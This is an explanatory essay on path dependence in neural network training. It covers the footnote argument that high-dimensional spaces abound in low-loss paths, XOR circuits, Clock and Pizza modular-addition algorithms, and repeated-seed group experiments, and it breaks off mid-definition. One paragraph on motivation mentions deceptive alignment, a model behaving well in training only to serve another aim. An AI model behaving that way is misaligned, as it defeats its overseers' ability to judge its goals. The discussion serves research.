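# Different circuits for the same task, and whether high-dimensional parameter spaces make the training path matter less

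## The claim, where it comes from and the terms it uses

In machine learning, path dependence is how strongly a trained neural network's behaviour depends on the details and order of its training. Two teams can train the same kind of network on the same data and get different networks, because training involves chance and no two teams do everything identically. The two networks will still behave alike if path dependence is low, even on inputs that weren't in the training data, but if it is high, a chance difference early in training can affect how the final network behaves.

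One argument for expecting low path dependence is based on the number of parameters in a large network. Such a network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, so training can change it in as many directions. With so many directions available, the argument goes, some route always leads from one way of solving a task to another. Training therefore need not keep the first solution it finds, and the influence of its early steps fades. Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger, two AI safety researchers, recorded this argument in September 2022 in a footnote to *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

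The footnote is very short, and nearly every word in it is a technical term.

### Loss, parameters and training

A neural network consists of small computing units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results together with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (relu), which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise.

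A network's parameters are its weights and biases. Parameter space has one dimension for each parameter, so every point in it is one possible network. The loss measures how far a network's outputs on the training data are from the correct ones. It gives each point a height, which is why researchers talk about valleys and ridges. A solution is any point where the loss is low.

Gradient descent is the usual way to find parameters with low loss. It computes how steeply the loss changes with each parameter, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Jurafsky and Martin (2024) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that the weights have to start at small random values, and that in practice each step uses only a small batch of the data. A number called the seed fixes the random starting values and the order of the examples, so a new seed changes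 both.

### Two networks that compute XOR

The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has a small place in the history of the field, because Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the kind then in use cannot compute it. A network with two hidden units (units between the input and the output) can, and it can do so in more than one way. Here are two:

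- Network A: relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1)
- Network B: relu(x1 + x2) − 2 relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

Both networks come from textbooks. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) gives A as one of infinitely many solutions. Jurafsky and Martin present B, which they take from an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. Their version applies an extra relu to the output, which doesn't change the result for inputs between 0 and 1. The table lists the value of each hidden unit and each output for the four inputs where XOR is defined and one where it isn't.

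| Input (x1, x2) | XOR | relu(x1 − x2) | relu(x2 − x1) | Output of A | relu(x1 + x2) | relu(x1 + x2 − 1) | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the training data are the four inputs made of 0s and 1s, and the loss is the average squared error, both networks have a loss of exactly zero, so testing them on the training data can't tell them apart.

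A and B compute the answer differently. A's first hidden unit detects "x1 without x2", its second detects "x2 without x1", and the output adds the two. B's first unit counts how many inputs are on, and its second responds only when both are on. The output subtracts twice the second unit's signal from the count, so it is 0 when both inputs are on. Each of these parts is a very small circuit, meaning a group of a network's components that together compute one identifiable part of a task. The way a network splits a task into such parts is its factorisation. A and B are dissimilar solutions because they fit the same training data through different factorisations.

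In the last row of the table, at (0.5, 0.5), network A outputs 0 and network B outputs 1, a gap as large as the one between XOR's two answers. A depends only on the difference between the inputs and B only on their sum. It follows from their formulas that, in the square with corners at the four training inputs, B exceeds A by twice the distance to the nearest edge, so within the square they agree only on its border. If someone used one of these networks on inputs between 0 and 1, it would matter which one training had produced.

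Each network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, which gives it nine parameters: four weights into the hidden units, two hidden biases, two weights out and one output bias. A and B are therefore two points in a nine-dimensional parameter space. Distance in that space is a poor guide to dissimilarity, because swapping A's two hidden units gives a different point that computes the same function from the same parts. Two solutions are dissimilar only if they do the task differently.

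Deciding whether two networks do a task differently is harder than the labels above suggest. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) formally define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's units and connections that contains at least one path from input to output. They trained a small XOR network with two hidden layers of three units, listed every possible circuit in it, and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Eighty-five circuits reproduced XOR perfectly, and the units of each could be consistently read as logic gates in more than 500 ways on average. Even network B allows more than one reading, since its first unit can be read as a counter or as a plain "or".

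So speaking of *the* circuit in a network is risky, and two networks can seem to have different factorisations only because of how someone chose to describe them. The disagreement at (0.5, 0.5) is stronger evidence because it holds under every description.

### Paths, barriers and grokking

Suppose someone changes one solution into another by adjusting the parameters a little at a time. The parameters trace a continuous path through parameter space, which is called a low-loss path if the training loss stays low all along it.

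The simplest path between two networks is a straight line. At each point t from 0 to 1 along it, every parameter equals (1 − t) times its value in the first network plus t times its value in the second. The barrier is the rise in loss along a path between two solutions, and its size depends on the path. The straight line between two networks may cross a high barrier while a curve between the same two crosses none. The argument about high dimensions requires only that some path without a barrier exists, and that path can be curved.

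Grokking is a rise in test accuracy (accuracy on examples held back from training), often sudden, that comes long after the network has fitted its training data. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk that predates the post, Hubinger describes the standard case, in which a network trained on an arithmetic task spends a very long time learning what he calls "random stuff" and then converges on the exact algorithm. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract from 2025, contrasts grokking with "steady" learning, in which training and test loss improve together. Grokking is relevant to path dependence because the network already had a solution with low training loss and then moved to another one.

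### What Hebbar and Hubinger wrote

The post defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of the training procedure and how training unfolds. Much of it lists what that could mean in practice, such as whether runs with different seeds differ, whether they differ along a spectrum or fall into a few distinct clusters, and whether the finished network can be predicted from the half-trained one. Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that the answers are correlated, but they say plainly that this is a guess.

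They list possible mechanisms on each side, including three for high path dependence. First, a network might settle into one of several stable ontologies (basic sets of concepts for sorting its inputs). Second, early features might "kill gradients", because once one circuit handles some examples well, the loss on those examples has little slope left to drive gradient descent towards building another circuit for the same task. Third, some abilities might need a long chain of steps that are not useful individually, so whether the chain forms would depend on which components the network already happens to have.

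Hebbar and Hubinger give three mechanisms for low path dependence. The first is an abrupt change, like grokking, that wipes out the early circuits. The second is that the correct ontology might be overdetermined, meaning that there is only one good way to divide up the task and every run finds it. The third is "an abundance of low loss paths between seemingly dissimilar solutions". In a footnote to this phrase, they equate dissimilar solutions with different factorisations of the task into circuits, and argue that paths are "always abundant in high-dimensional spaces". They give no derivation or citation for this, and they put the words in quotation marks without attributing them to anyone, so the line reads like common wisdom they are passing on.

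They call themselves "mostly agnostic" about whether path dependence is high or low and say they hope to prompt experiments, so it would be unfair to treat the footnote as their considered view. In the earlier talk, Hubinger leaned "a little bit towards low path dependence" but said both were still real possibilities. The talk also contains a stronger version of the footnote's argument. In that version, the space of models is so high-dimensional that training can reach essentially the whole manifold (the continuous surface) of minimal-loss solutions, and it then selects the simplest one according to some built-in set of biases. The footnote keeps the claim that many routes are available but leaves out the selection step, which turns out to be a sizeable omission.

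They cared about path dependence for practical reasons. If researchers could inspect a model's goals halfway through training, while it was still simple enough to understand, high path dependence would mean that their findings would probably still hold for the finished model. With low path dependence, later training might replace the structure they had inspected. But high path dependence would also mean that two companies following nearly the same recipe could get models with different safety properties, whereas low path dependence would make their models much alike. Hubinger was particularly worried about deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other aim. During training, its behaviour is the same as that of a model that pursues good behaviour for its own sake, much as A and B are indistinguishable on the four training inputs.

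### The argument as three premises

Spelled out, the footnote's argument needs something like this:

1. Dissimilar solutions to the same task exist, and training reaches more than one of them.
2. Low-loss paths join these solutions.
3. Training moves along those paths.

Therefore, the outcome of training depends little on its early history.

A and B establish the first half of premise 1 for one tiny task. The second half concerns what gradient descent does. Researchers can gather evidence on it by examining how trained networks work, or by repeating a training run with many seeds and counting the different solutions. For XOR, the second half seems to hold. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) reports a sweep of gradient descent runs on networks with two hidden relu units, in which 296 converged networks reached six qualitatively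 distinct solutions. (The sweep used a different loss, cross-entropy, which these networks bring to zero only in the limit as their parameters grow, so the six are not exactly A and B and their variants.) An older experiment, in *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019), also started small relu networks from different random points. Most of those that converged learned the same function, and a second function was the next most common result. These experiments don't show how often large networks on realistic tasks behave the same way.

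If premise 1 is false and every run finds the same factorisation, the conclusion may well be true, but the explanation would be overdetermination rather than the paths. Similar results across repeated runs therefore support low path dependence without supporting this argument for it.

Premise 2, that paths are abundant, is the part of the argument stated in the footnote. In a landscape with two horizontal directions, a ring of hills is enough to close off a valley, but each further dimension adds a direction in which there might be a way round. Mathematicians can try to prove that there is one, though the question is then what the theorem has to assume. Researchers can also train two networks and search for a low-loss path between them. A successful search settles the matter for that pair, but a failed one may have missed a path that bends in a way the search didn't try. Two networks trained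 from different seeds may well share a factorisation, in which case a path between them is no evidence of a path between *dissimilar* solutions. Even for A and B, the table doesn't establish whether a low-loss path joins them.

Premise 3 looks like a small step from premise 2, and I'd-be-there-anyway reasoning makes it easy to skip.

A path through parameter space can exist without training following it. At both A and B, the error on every training example is zero, so the gradient is also zero and plain gradient descent doesn't move, however many paths lead away. The parameters move only if something else moves them, such as leftover loss, noise from the random batches, or an added penalty on large weights. The relevant evidence is therefore measurements of how parameters move once the loss is already low.

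The motion also has to go far enough before training ends. One diagram in the post shows two end states, possibly with a grokking-like path from one to the other, and a training run that stops before taking that path. Hebbar and Hubinger classify this case as *high* path dependence.

The footnote drops the idea that training picks certain solutions, so it doesn't address where the drift leads. If training drifts along low-loss paths without favouring any solution, its starting point and early history may have little effect on where it ends, but each run may still end somewhere different, and two laboratories' models could differ as much as ever. For the models to come out alike, the drift has to favour the same solutions in every run. The post distinguishes between how well a half-trained model predicts the final one and how well one run predicts another, and leaves open how these two kinds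 of consistency are related.

Researchers can also test the conclusion without testing the premises, by changing a network's early training and checking whether the change still has an effect at the end of training. Commenters under the post took up this idea, and one described a toy network in which the effect of about a hundred unusual early steps lasted for at least five thousand more steps.

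## Networks taken apart: how many ways of solving one task?

Networks A and B compute XOR differently because textbook authors set their weights that way. To learn whether gradient descent also produces different factorisations of one task, researchers have to work out what the parts of trained networks compute. This research is called mechanistic interpretability, and modular addition is one of its standard test cases. Several teams have analysed networks trained on modular addition, and they disagree about how many different solutions they have seen.

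### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Clock arithmetic uses p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Most of the experiments below use p = 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. The network receives two numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 58, and scores every possible answer c. Its answer is the c with the highest score. Researchers train the network on most of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions and keep the rest for testing, so a network that only memorises the training questions will fail the test.

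Trained networks often place the numbers round a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59, so its coordinates are (cos wa, sin wa). At frequency 1, the numbers from 0 to 58 go round the circle once, in order. At frequency 2, they go round twice, so each step covers twice the angle. Frequencies k and 59 − k give mirror-image arrangements, which leaves 29 different frequencies.

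With the numbers on a circle, adding them means adding their angles. School trigonometry gives a way to do this by multiplying sines and cosines:

- cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb
- sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

The network can then give each candidate c the score cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the Clock algorithm. Neel Nanda and colleagues had described it earlier in a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models). The multiplication is the difficult step, because a layer of relu units only adds up its inputs and cuts off negative values. Transformers can multiply using an extra mechanism, attention, which scales the information from one input by an amount that depends on the inputs themselves.

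The Pizza algorithm avoids multiplying. It takes the two points on the circle and finds the point halfway between them:

- midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The bracket on the right is a direction that depends only on a + b. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, and the regions around these lines are the slices of the pizza. The direction is at half the required angle, but the network can approximately double the angle because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Relu units can easily compute the absolute values, since |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). The resulting score for c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c), which is the Clock's score multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre.

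That extra factor makes the scores unreliable when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. For example, 40 and 11 differ by 29. At frequency 1 their midpoint is only about 0.03 from the centre, so all 59 scores are close to zero and a little noise could change the answer. At frequency 2 the two numbers are almost on top of each other, and their midpoint is about 1.00 from the centre. A network that adds up the scores from several frequencies can compensate for the pairs that each one handles poorly.

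Clock networks also benefit from several frequencies, though for another reason. One frequency can clearly separate two answers that another barely distinguishes. At frequency 1, the Clock scores the right answer 1 and the answer one above it 0.994. At frequency 29, it scores the same wrong answer −0.999.

So a network needs a handful of frequencies, and it hardly matters which. There are 118,755 ways to choose five of the 29. Some of these choices are the same solution under new names. For example, doubling every number (modulo 59) keeps all the sums correct but turns a circuit for frequency 1 into a circuit for frequency 2. There are 29 such renamings, counting a multiplier and its negative as one. The choices fall into 4,095 families that no renaming connects, so even a single algorithm on this small task has thousands of versions that use different frequencies.

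### Two algorithms or one?

Zhong and colleagues compared two small transformers that differed only in their attention. Model B had ordinary attention. Model A had a constant in its place, so it could only add its two inputs together before passing them to the relu layer. They trained on 80% of the 3,481 pairs, and in their main experiments they kept only the runs that answered every held-out pair correctly.

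The evidence that the two models work differently comes mostly from their scores. If a network uses the Pizza algorithm, its score for the right answer should shrink as the two numbers move apart on the circle. Model A's did, but Model B's did not. With Model A reduced to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

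They also tested each model with some of its circles removed. With one circle left, Model A answered 32.8% of the questions correctly, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b, as the midpoint argument predicts. With three circles left, Model A answered 91.4% correctly and Model B answered all of them correctly.

To classify networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the first input's embedding (the learned list of numbers representing that input) and in the second's. It is close to 1 for a Pizza network, because addition treats both inputs alike. It was 0.99 for Model A and 0.33 for Model B. Distance irrelevance is low when the score for the right answer depends strongly on a − b. It was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

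They then trained many transformers of different widths, with attention strengths ranging between the two extremes. Networks with weak attention learned Pizzas and those with strong attention learned Clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary was at a higher attention strength.

Most of the variation followed the architecture, so this is weaker support than it sounds for the premise that training reaches dissimilar solutions. With the same parameters, a transformer computes a different function when its attention is switched off, so Models A and B aren't two points in one loss landscape, and no path in parameter space connects them. The argument about high-dimensional spaces requires two solutions that the *same* network could have reached.

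Zhong and colleagues have a little evidence of that kind. They trained very wide transformers with full attention and "after several tries" (they don't say how many) got one that met their definition of a Pizza, so chance seems to decide the outcome in at least some settings. They also saw a Pizza-like pattern appear early in the training of a network with full attention and later fade, which is relevant to whether training moves between solutions.

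Their classification left out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had embeddings that formed circles, and among deeper ones the share was about 6 to 12%. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that most networks used some third method.

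McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, offer a more ordinary explanation. Researchers look for circles by plotting the two directions in which the embeddings vary most. If those directions belong to different frequencies, the plot shows a looping curve even though each frequency has its own circle. In one network with frequencies 8, 25, 35 and 42, for example, the plot showed a circle when both directions came from the same frequency and a looping curve otherwise.

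Their larger claim is that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm, which they relate to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, if n is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor other than 1, then a number's remainders when divided by each factor determine its remainder when divided by n. For example, since 7 × 13 = 91, only one number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets.

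Since 59 is prime, it has no factors to use in this way. But a relu unit that responds to a wave of some frequency is active for some answers and inactive for others, so it still narrows down the candidates, though imprecisely. McCracken and colleagues call the resulting fuzzy set of candidates an approximate coset. A network combines several frequencies until one answer stands out. The researchers estimate heuristically that the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of p, with about four or five needed for p = 59.

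They tested this on far more networks than Zhong and colleagues' analysis of Models A and B covered. They trained 500 networks for each combination of three architectures (a plain ReLU network, a Pizza-type transformer and a Clock-type transformer) and four widths. A simple wave described most first-layer neurons well, increasingly so in wider networks. They also trained networks across a grid of learning rates and weight penalties, with ten seeds per setting. Over large parts of the grid, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy. In the deeper transformers, the later layers needed an additional wave in a + b.

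In a further experiment they used p = 66, which is not prime, and the networks preferred frequencies that line up with its factors. This supports the theory, because nothing about waves in general gives a reason to expect that preference.

McCracken and colleagues allow that Clock and Pizza circuits can differ, but compare them to different implementations of breadth-first search, a standard procedure for exploring a network of connected points. The procedure is the same whether a programmer stores the waiting points in a linked list or a queue. Their abstraction also leaves out a difference in their own results. When p = 59, a plain network with one hidden layer and a separate input line for each number uses all 29 frequencies, but it needs only a handful with a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer, and they say they don't know why.

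A second paper from largely the same team, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that Clock-type and Pizza-type transformers implement the same algorithm, and that the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it "does not occur naturally in practice". The team treats the joint activity of all neurons that share a frequency as a shape, with one point for each pair of inputs.

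The core of their argument is short enough to follow in full. Suppose that the signal entering each first-layer neuron is the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, and that the two waves have the same shift s. Then

- cos(wa + s) + cos(wb + s) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos s − (sin wa + sin wb) sin s

The two brackets are the same for every neuron in the group, and only the shift varies. The brackets are the coordinates of the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. Each neuron's activity therefore depends on the inputs only through these two numbers, and the joint activity fills a flat disc. If the shifts for a and b are independent, the sum doesn't simplify like this. The joint activity then retains all four coordinates of the two points and forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

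To see which shape occurs, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained four architectures: the two kinds of transformer, a plain network that receives the sum of the two embeddings, and a plain network that receives them side by side. In one test, they recorded where each neuron is most active in 703 networks of each architecture, according to their appendix, though the main text can be read as 703 in total. In another, they trained 100 seeds of each model at depths of one to three layers and counted the loops and holes in the shapes.

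Three of the architectures mostly produced discs in the first layer. The network with side-by-side embeddings produced a torus, which makes sense because it has separate weights for a and b, and nothing forces the shifts to match. The neurons of the two kinds of transformer were 0.03 apart on a standard measure of the distance between distributions, where zero means identical, while those of the two plain networks were 0.29 apart.

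This is convincing evidence that Clock-type transformers begin much like Pizza-type ones, but weaker evidence that they are the same throughout. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues ran Zhong and colleagues' measures on their own networks, the two kinds of transformer were 0.78 apart on gradient symmetricity, although the groups overlapped and no measure separated every case. They also report that some first-layer neurons in the transformers with full attention carry a wave in a + b, which is the product a Clock is supposed to compute. So "Clock" and "Pizza" may be better names for two ends of a range than for two separate algorithms.

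Their account of the disc and the torus is also closer to Hebbar and Hubinger's footnote than it first appears. They say that the architectures "factor" one map, from pairs of numbers to a circle, through different intermediate shapes, and they count this as universality. Hebbar and Hubinger equated dissimilar solutions with different factorisations, so under that definition the disc and the torus would be dissimilar. The two groups could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the networks found the same solution.

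### From addition to permutations

These results all concern differences between architectures. Experiments on a family of related tasks give cleaner evidence about the effect of chance, because researchers kept the architecture fixed and changed only the random seed.

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. The rule has to satisfy a few conditions, such as every combination being reversible. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, known as S5, where combining means doing one rearrangement after the other. Doing the same two rearrangements in the opposite order can give a different result. Networks trained on a group receive two members, a and b, and have to output their combination, ab.

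Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a general algorithm for any finite group, based on a branch of mathematics called representation theory. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of the group in such a way that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the members. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for a and b.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for ab.
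3. For each candidate c, multiply the result by the matrix for the reverse of c and add up the diagonal entries of the product. This sum, the character, is at its highest when c = ab.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations by the angles wa and wb, and the algorithm becomes the Clock. Each frequency is one representation. S5 has six basic representations that carry any information. The simplest, sign, records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, and the others go up to 6 × 6.

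In the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, sign and standard together explained 85% of the variation in the scores. The other 15% seemed to be noise, since removing it cut the test loss by 70%. Of the 128 neurons, 119 were used for standard, 7 for sign, and 2 never activated. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that corresponded to the standard matrix for ab raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

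They then asked whether other networks do the same thing, distinguishing strong from weak universality. Strong universality holds if all similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality requires only that each network implement a somewhat arbitrary selection of circuits from one common family. They could describe every network with their algorithm across seven groups, two architectures and four seeds for each, which supports the weak version.

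The strong version failed. In 50 runs on S5 that differed only in seed, most networks learned two representations, typically sign and standard, but some learned more, and some used the second 4 × 4 representation or one of the two 5 × 5 ones. None used the 6 × 6 one. The networks also did not settle on whichever option was best, since the second 4 × 4 representation turned up less often than standard even though it gives a lower loss for weights of the same overall size.

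These 50 runs are the best support in this literature for the claim that training reaches more than one solution, because they share an architecture and a task but ended up with different parts. Renaming makes some sets of frequencies in modular addition equivalent, but it cannot do the same here, because no renaming turns a 4 × 4 matrix into a 5 × 5 one. Someone who cares only about the general method could still say that all 50 networks do the same thing, which is to multiply matrices and compare characters.

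Researchers dispute whether the networks do multiply matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues took apart networks trained on permutations and, according to McCracken and colleagues, concluded that the networks rely on cosets instead. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the larger one, such as the rearrangements that leave object 1 where it is. Combining a single member of the group with every member of a subgroup gives a coset. For instance, the 24 rearrangements of five objects that move object 1 to position 3 form a coset. On this account, the network computes which cosets contain the answer and finds the member they have in common. The final positions of all five objects determine the rearrangement, so the network can identify it without multiplying matrices.

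The two accounts are hard to tell apart, as an example from S5 illustrates. Suppose a network scores each candidate c by counting how many of the five objects c and ab send to the same position. This is pure coset-checking, but the count equals 1 plus the character of the standard representation. Checking whether c and ab are both even or both odd likewise gives the sign character, apart from a rescaling. Either method would therefore produce the scores that Chughtai and colleagues found.

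Only evidence from inside the network can distinguish between them, and that evidence is mixed. In the neurons that Chughtai and colleagues assigned to the standard representation, the matrix for ab accounted for only 11% of the variation, compared with almost 77% for the separate matrices of a and b. They suggest that some of the leftover activity is a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU layer. Their removal experiments show that the 11% is the part the network depends on. But the entries of the matrix for ab also encode which cosets ab belongs to, so removing them removes the coset information too.

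Modular addition with a prime p can't settle the question, because the group has only trivial subgroups and the exact coset account doesn't apply. A better test would use two groups with the same character table but different subgroups. Any difference in how networks handle the two groups couldn't come from the characters alone.

McCracken and colleagues favor the coset explanation and conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group. They note that this conjecture rests on two extreme cases, cyclic groups and permutation groups, and leave the groups in between to future work.

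Whether the coset account is right matters less for the argument about path dependence than one might expect. Chughtai and colleagues identified the representations in their 50 runs from the scores, regardless of how the neurons produced them. If the coset account is right, different seeds still led to different selections, but of cosets instead of matrices.

### One network, many descriptions

In the dispute over Clocks and Pizzas, two teams drew different conclusions from the same weights. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained their own networks, but they also downloaded the trained Models A and B that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found the same disc in both. They reported one algorithm where Zhong and colleagues had reported two.

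The two teams could reach different explanations without either making a mistake. The small XOR network that Méloux and colleagues searched also allowed many circuits and many interpretations of each. Researchers call this an identifiability problem because the evidence from the network fits more than one description. The matrix and coset explanations are another example, on a task whose mathematics people understand completely.

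This can make the count of solutions too high or too low. Someone who describes two networks in different kinds of terms can see two factorisations where there is one. That may have happened with the looping curves, which looked like a family of unknown algorithms until McCracken and colleagues separated the frequencies.

The opposite mistake is to describe networks so abstractly that nothing could count as a difference. The description "computes a + b modulo 59" fits every network that solves the task, so it makes universality true by definition. McCracken and colleagues' algorithm is much more specific, and its predictions about the number of frequencies and the preference for certain frequencies at p = 66 could have failed. But it allows any choice of frequencies and any way of computing the waves, so it can describe two networks that share no circuit.

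It helps to choose one measurement in advance and apply it to every network. Gradient symmetricity may not capture what an algorithm is, but its value for a given network doesn't depend on who measures it, so if two networks have different values, the networks themselves differ. Damaging the networks also exposed a difference that remains however we describe them. When reduced to one circle, Model A failed at particular values of a − b and Model B didn't. Chughtai and colleagues also used a fixed standard for the 50 runs on S5, comparing every network's scores with the same list of characters.

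### A scale of sameness

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "the same solution" to mean different degrees of similarity. The table lists these degrees from strictest to loosest, with the findings for each.

| Level | Two networks are the same if | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | every parameter has the same value | Models A and B as two teams analysed them: identical files, different verdicts |
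| Weights up to reordering | the parameters match once someone reorders the hidden neurons | XOR network A and the copy with its two hidden units swapped |
| Features | they represent the same properties of the input, such as the same frequencies | Chughtai and colleagues: features differ between seeds on S5 |
| Factorisation | they split the task into the same parts | Zhong and colleagues: Clock and Pizza differ; Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues: nearly the same, but disc and torus differ; McCracken and colleagues: one template covers them all |
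| Behaviour on new inputs | they give the same answers outside the training data | Clock and Pizza networks agree on all 3,481 pairs; XOR networks A and B disagree at (0.5, 0.5) |

The boundary between features and factorisation is the hardest to draw. In the S5 networks each representation has its own circuit, so two networks with different representations have different features and also divide the work into different parts. That fits Hebbar and Hubinger's description of dissimilar solutions. A stricter definition might also require the parts to combine differently, as they do in XOR networks A and B, where one adds two detectors and the other subtracts a correction from a count. By that definition the 50 runs are 50 versions of one solution, and the only remaining evidence that chance alone leads to dissimilar solutions is Zhong and colleagues' single wide Pizza network and a few XOR experiments.

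Networks can differ in the upper rows of the table without differing in the bottom row. A Clock network and a Pizza network that both solve modular addition give the same answer on all 3,481 possible pairs, so there are no new inputs to test them on. Their behavior differs only in how confident they are on pairs from opposite sides of the circle and in which pairs they get wrong after damage. The same is true of S5, which has 14,400 pairs. Path dependence is worrying because networks that pass the same tests may behave differently on new inputs, and the tasks that researchers can analyze most thoroughly are therefore poor places to look for this.

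The second row matters when searching for low-loss paths. The 128 hidden neurons of the S5 network can be reordered in 128! ways, about 4 × 10^215, and every ordering computes the same function with the same circuits. A low-loss path between two orderings would only join copies of one solution, so it would not be evidence for premise 2.

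## Repeated training runs: which solution appears and how often

Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks learned different circuits for S5 depending on the seed, but a network that has learned S5 gives the same answers whichever circuits it uses. To test whether the seed can also change a network's answers, researchers choose training data that fit more than one rule and train many networks on them, changing only the seed. Then they test each network on inputs where the rules give different answers. In the XOR example, networks A and B both fit the four training inputs but give different answers at (0.5, 0.5).

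Each network's answers on the test inputs show which rule it follows, so it is practical to compare thousands of runs without examining the networks' internals. Networks that follow different rules must differ internally, but two networks that follow the same rule may still have different factorisations, so counting rules can miss some dissimilar solutions.

### Two groups that share most of their answers

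The group-intersection study applies this design to two groups of the same size that share one set of labels. Its networks train only on the questions that have the same answer in both groups.

Their main pair was S5 and a group called A5×Z/2Z, which also has 120 members. A5 is the set of 60 even rearrangements of five objects. Every rearrangement in S5 is either even or an even rearrangement combined with a swap of objects 1 and 2, so it can have a two-part label (h, k), where h is even and k is 1 if the swap is present and 0 if not. The two groups combine these labels differently:

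- In A5×Z/2Z, the parts never interact. The answer to (h1, k1) and (h2, k2) is (h1h2, k1 + k2), where 1 + 1 counts as 0.
- In S5, the answer is the same if k1 = 0. If k1 = 1, the swap has to move past h2, which turns h2 into a version of itself with objects 1 and 2 in each other's roles.

The groups therefore agree on all 7,200 questions with k1 = 0. They also agree when k1 = 1 if exchanging objects 1 and 2 leaves h2 unchanged. This is true of 6 of the 60 even rearrangements, which adds 720 questions. In total, the groups agree on 7,920 of the 14,400 questions, or 55%. On the other 6,480, a network can match S5 or A5×Z/2Z but not both.

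The researchers trained 100 networks with one hidden layer on all the shared questions. Every training step used the whole training set, so the random starting weights were the only difference between runs. About 4% of the networks learned S5, about 6% learned A5×Z/2Z, and about 90% learned neither. Because so few networks learned either group, the researchers don't claim that one is more likely than the other.

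The 90% that the paper describes as having memorised the training set must also have learned something general about the part the groups have in common. Networks trained on a random 60% of the shared questions always went on to answer the other shared questions correctly. Outside that part, the networks that learned neither group gave many different sets of answers, most of which weren't simple mixtures of the two groups, so there were well over three distinct outcomes.

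For a larger sample, the researchers used smaller networks and smaller groups. S4, the group of 24 rearrangements of four objects, agrees with A4×Z/2Z on 336 of 576 questions. Of 10,000 networks, 6.5% learned S4, 0.5% learned A4×Z/2Z and 93% learned neither. Gradient descent can reach both groups from random starting weights, but it reached S4 about 13 times as often, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

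Other pairs of groups gave different results. In one pair, the groups have 96 members each and agree on 75% of questions, and networks only ever learned the group in which the order of combination doesn't matter. In another, the groups have 100 members each and agree on 51% of questions, and networks never learned either group, possibly because some answers were far more common than others in the training set. So premise 1 of the argument, that training reaches more than one solution, can hold for one task and fail for a similar one.

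### Is the more common solution the simpler one?

In his earlier talk, Hubinger suggested that training ends up at the simplest available solution. The group-intersection study offers a way to check this. The researchers measured the complexity of trained networks with the local learning coefficient (λ), which is lower when more parameter changes leave the loss nearly unchanged.

To define it, consider all the small changes someone could make to a solution's parameters, and the volume of those that raise the loss by less than some small amount ε. As ε gets smaller, so does the volume, roughly in proportion to ε^λ. Two examples with only two parameters, w1 and w2, show how this works:

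- If the loss is w1² + w2², the allowed changes fill a disc of radius √ε. Its area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1.
- If the loss is w1² alone, w2 can change freely. The allowed changes fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2.

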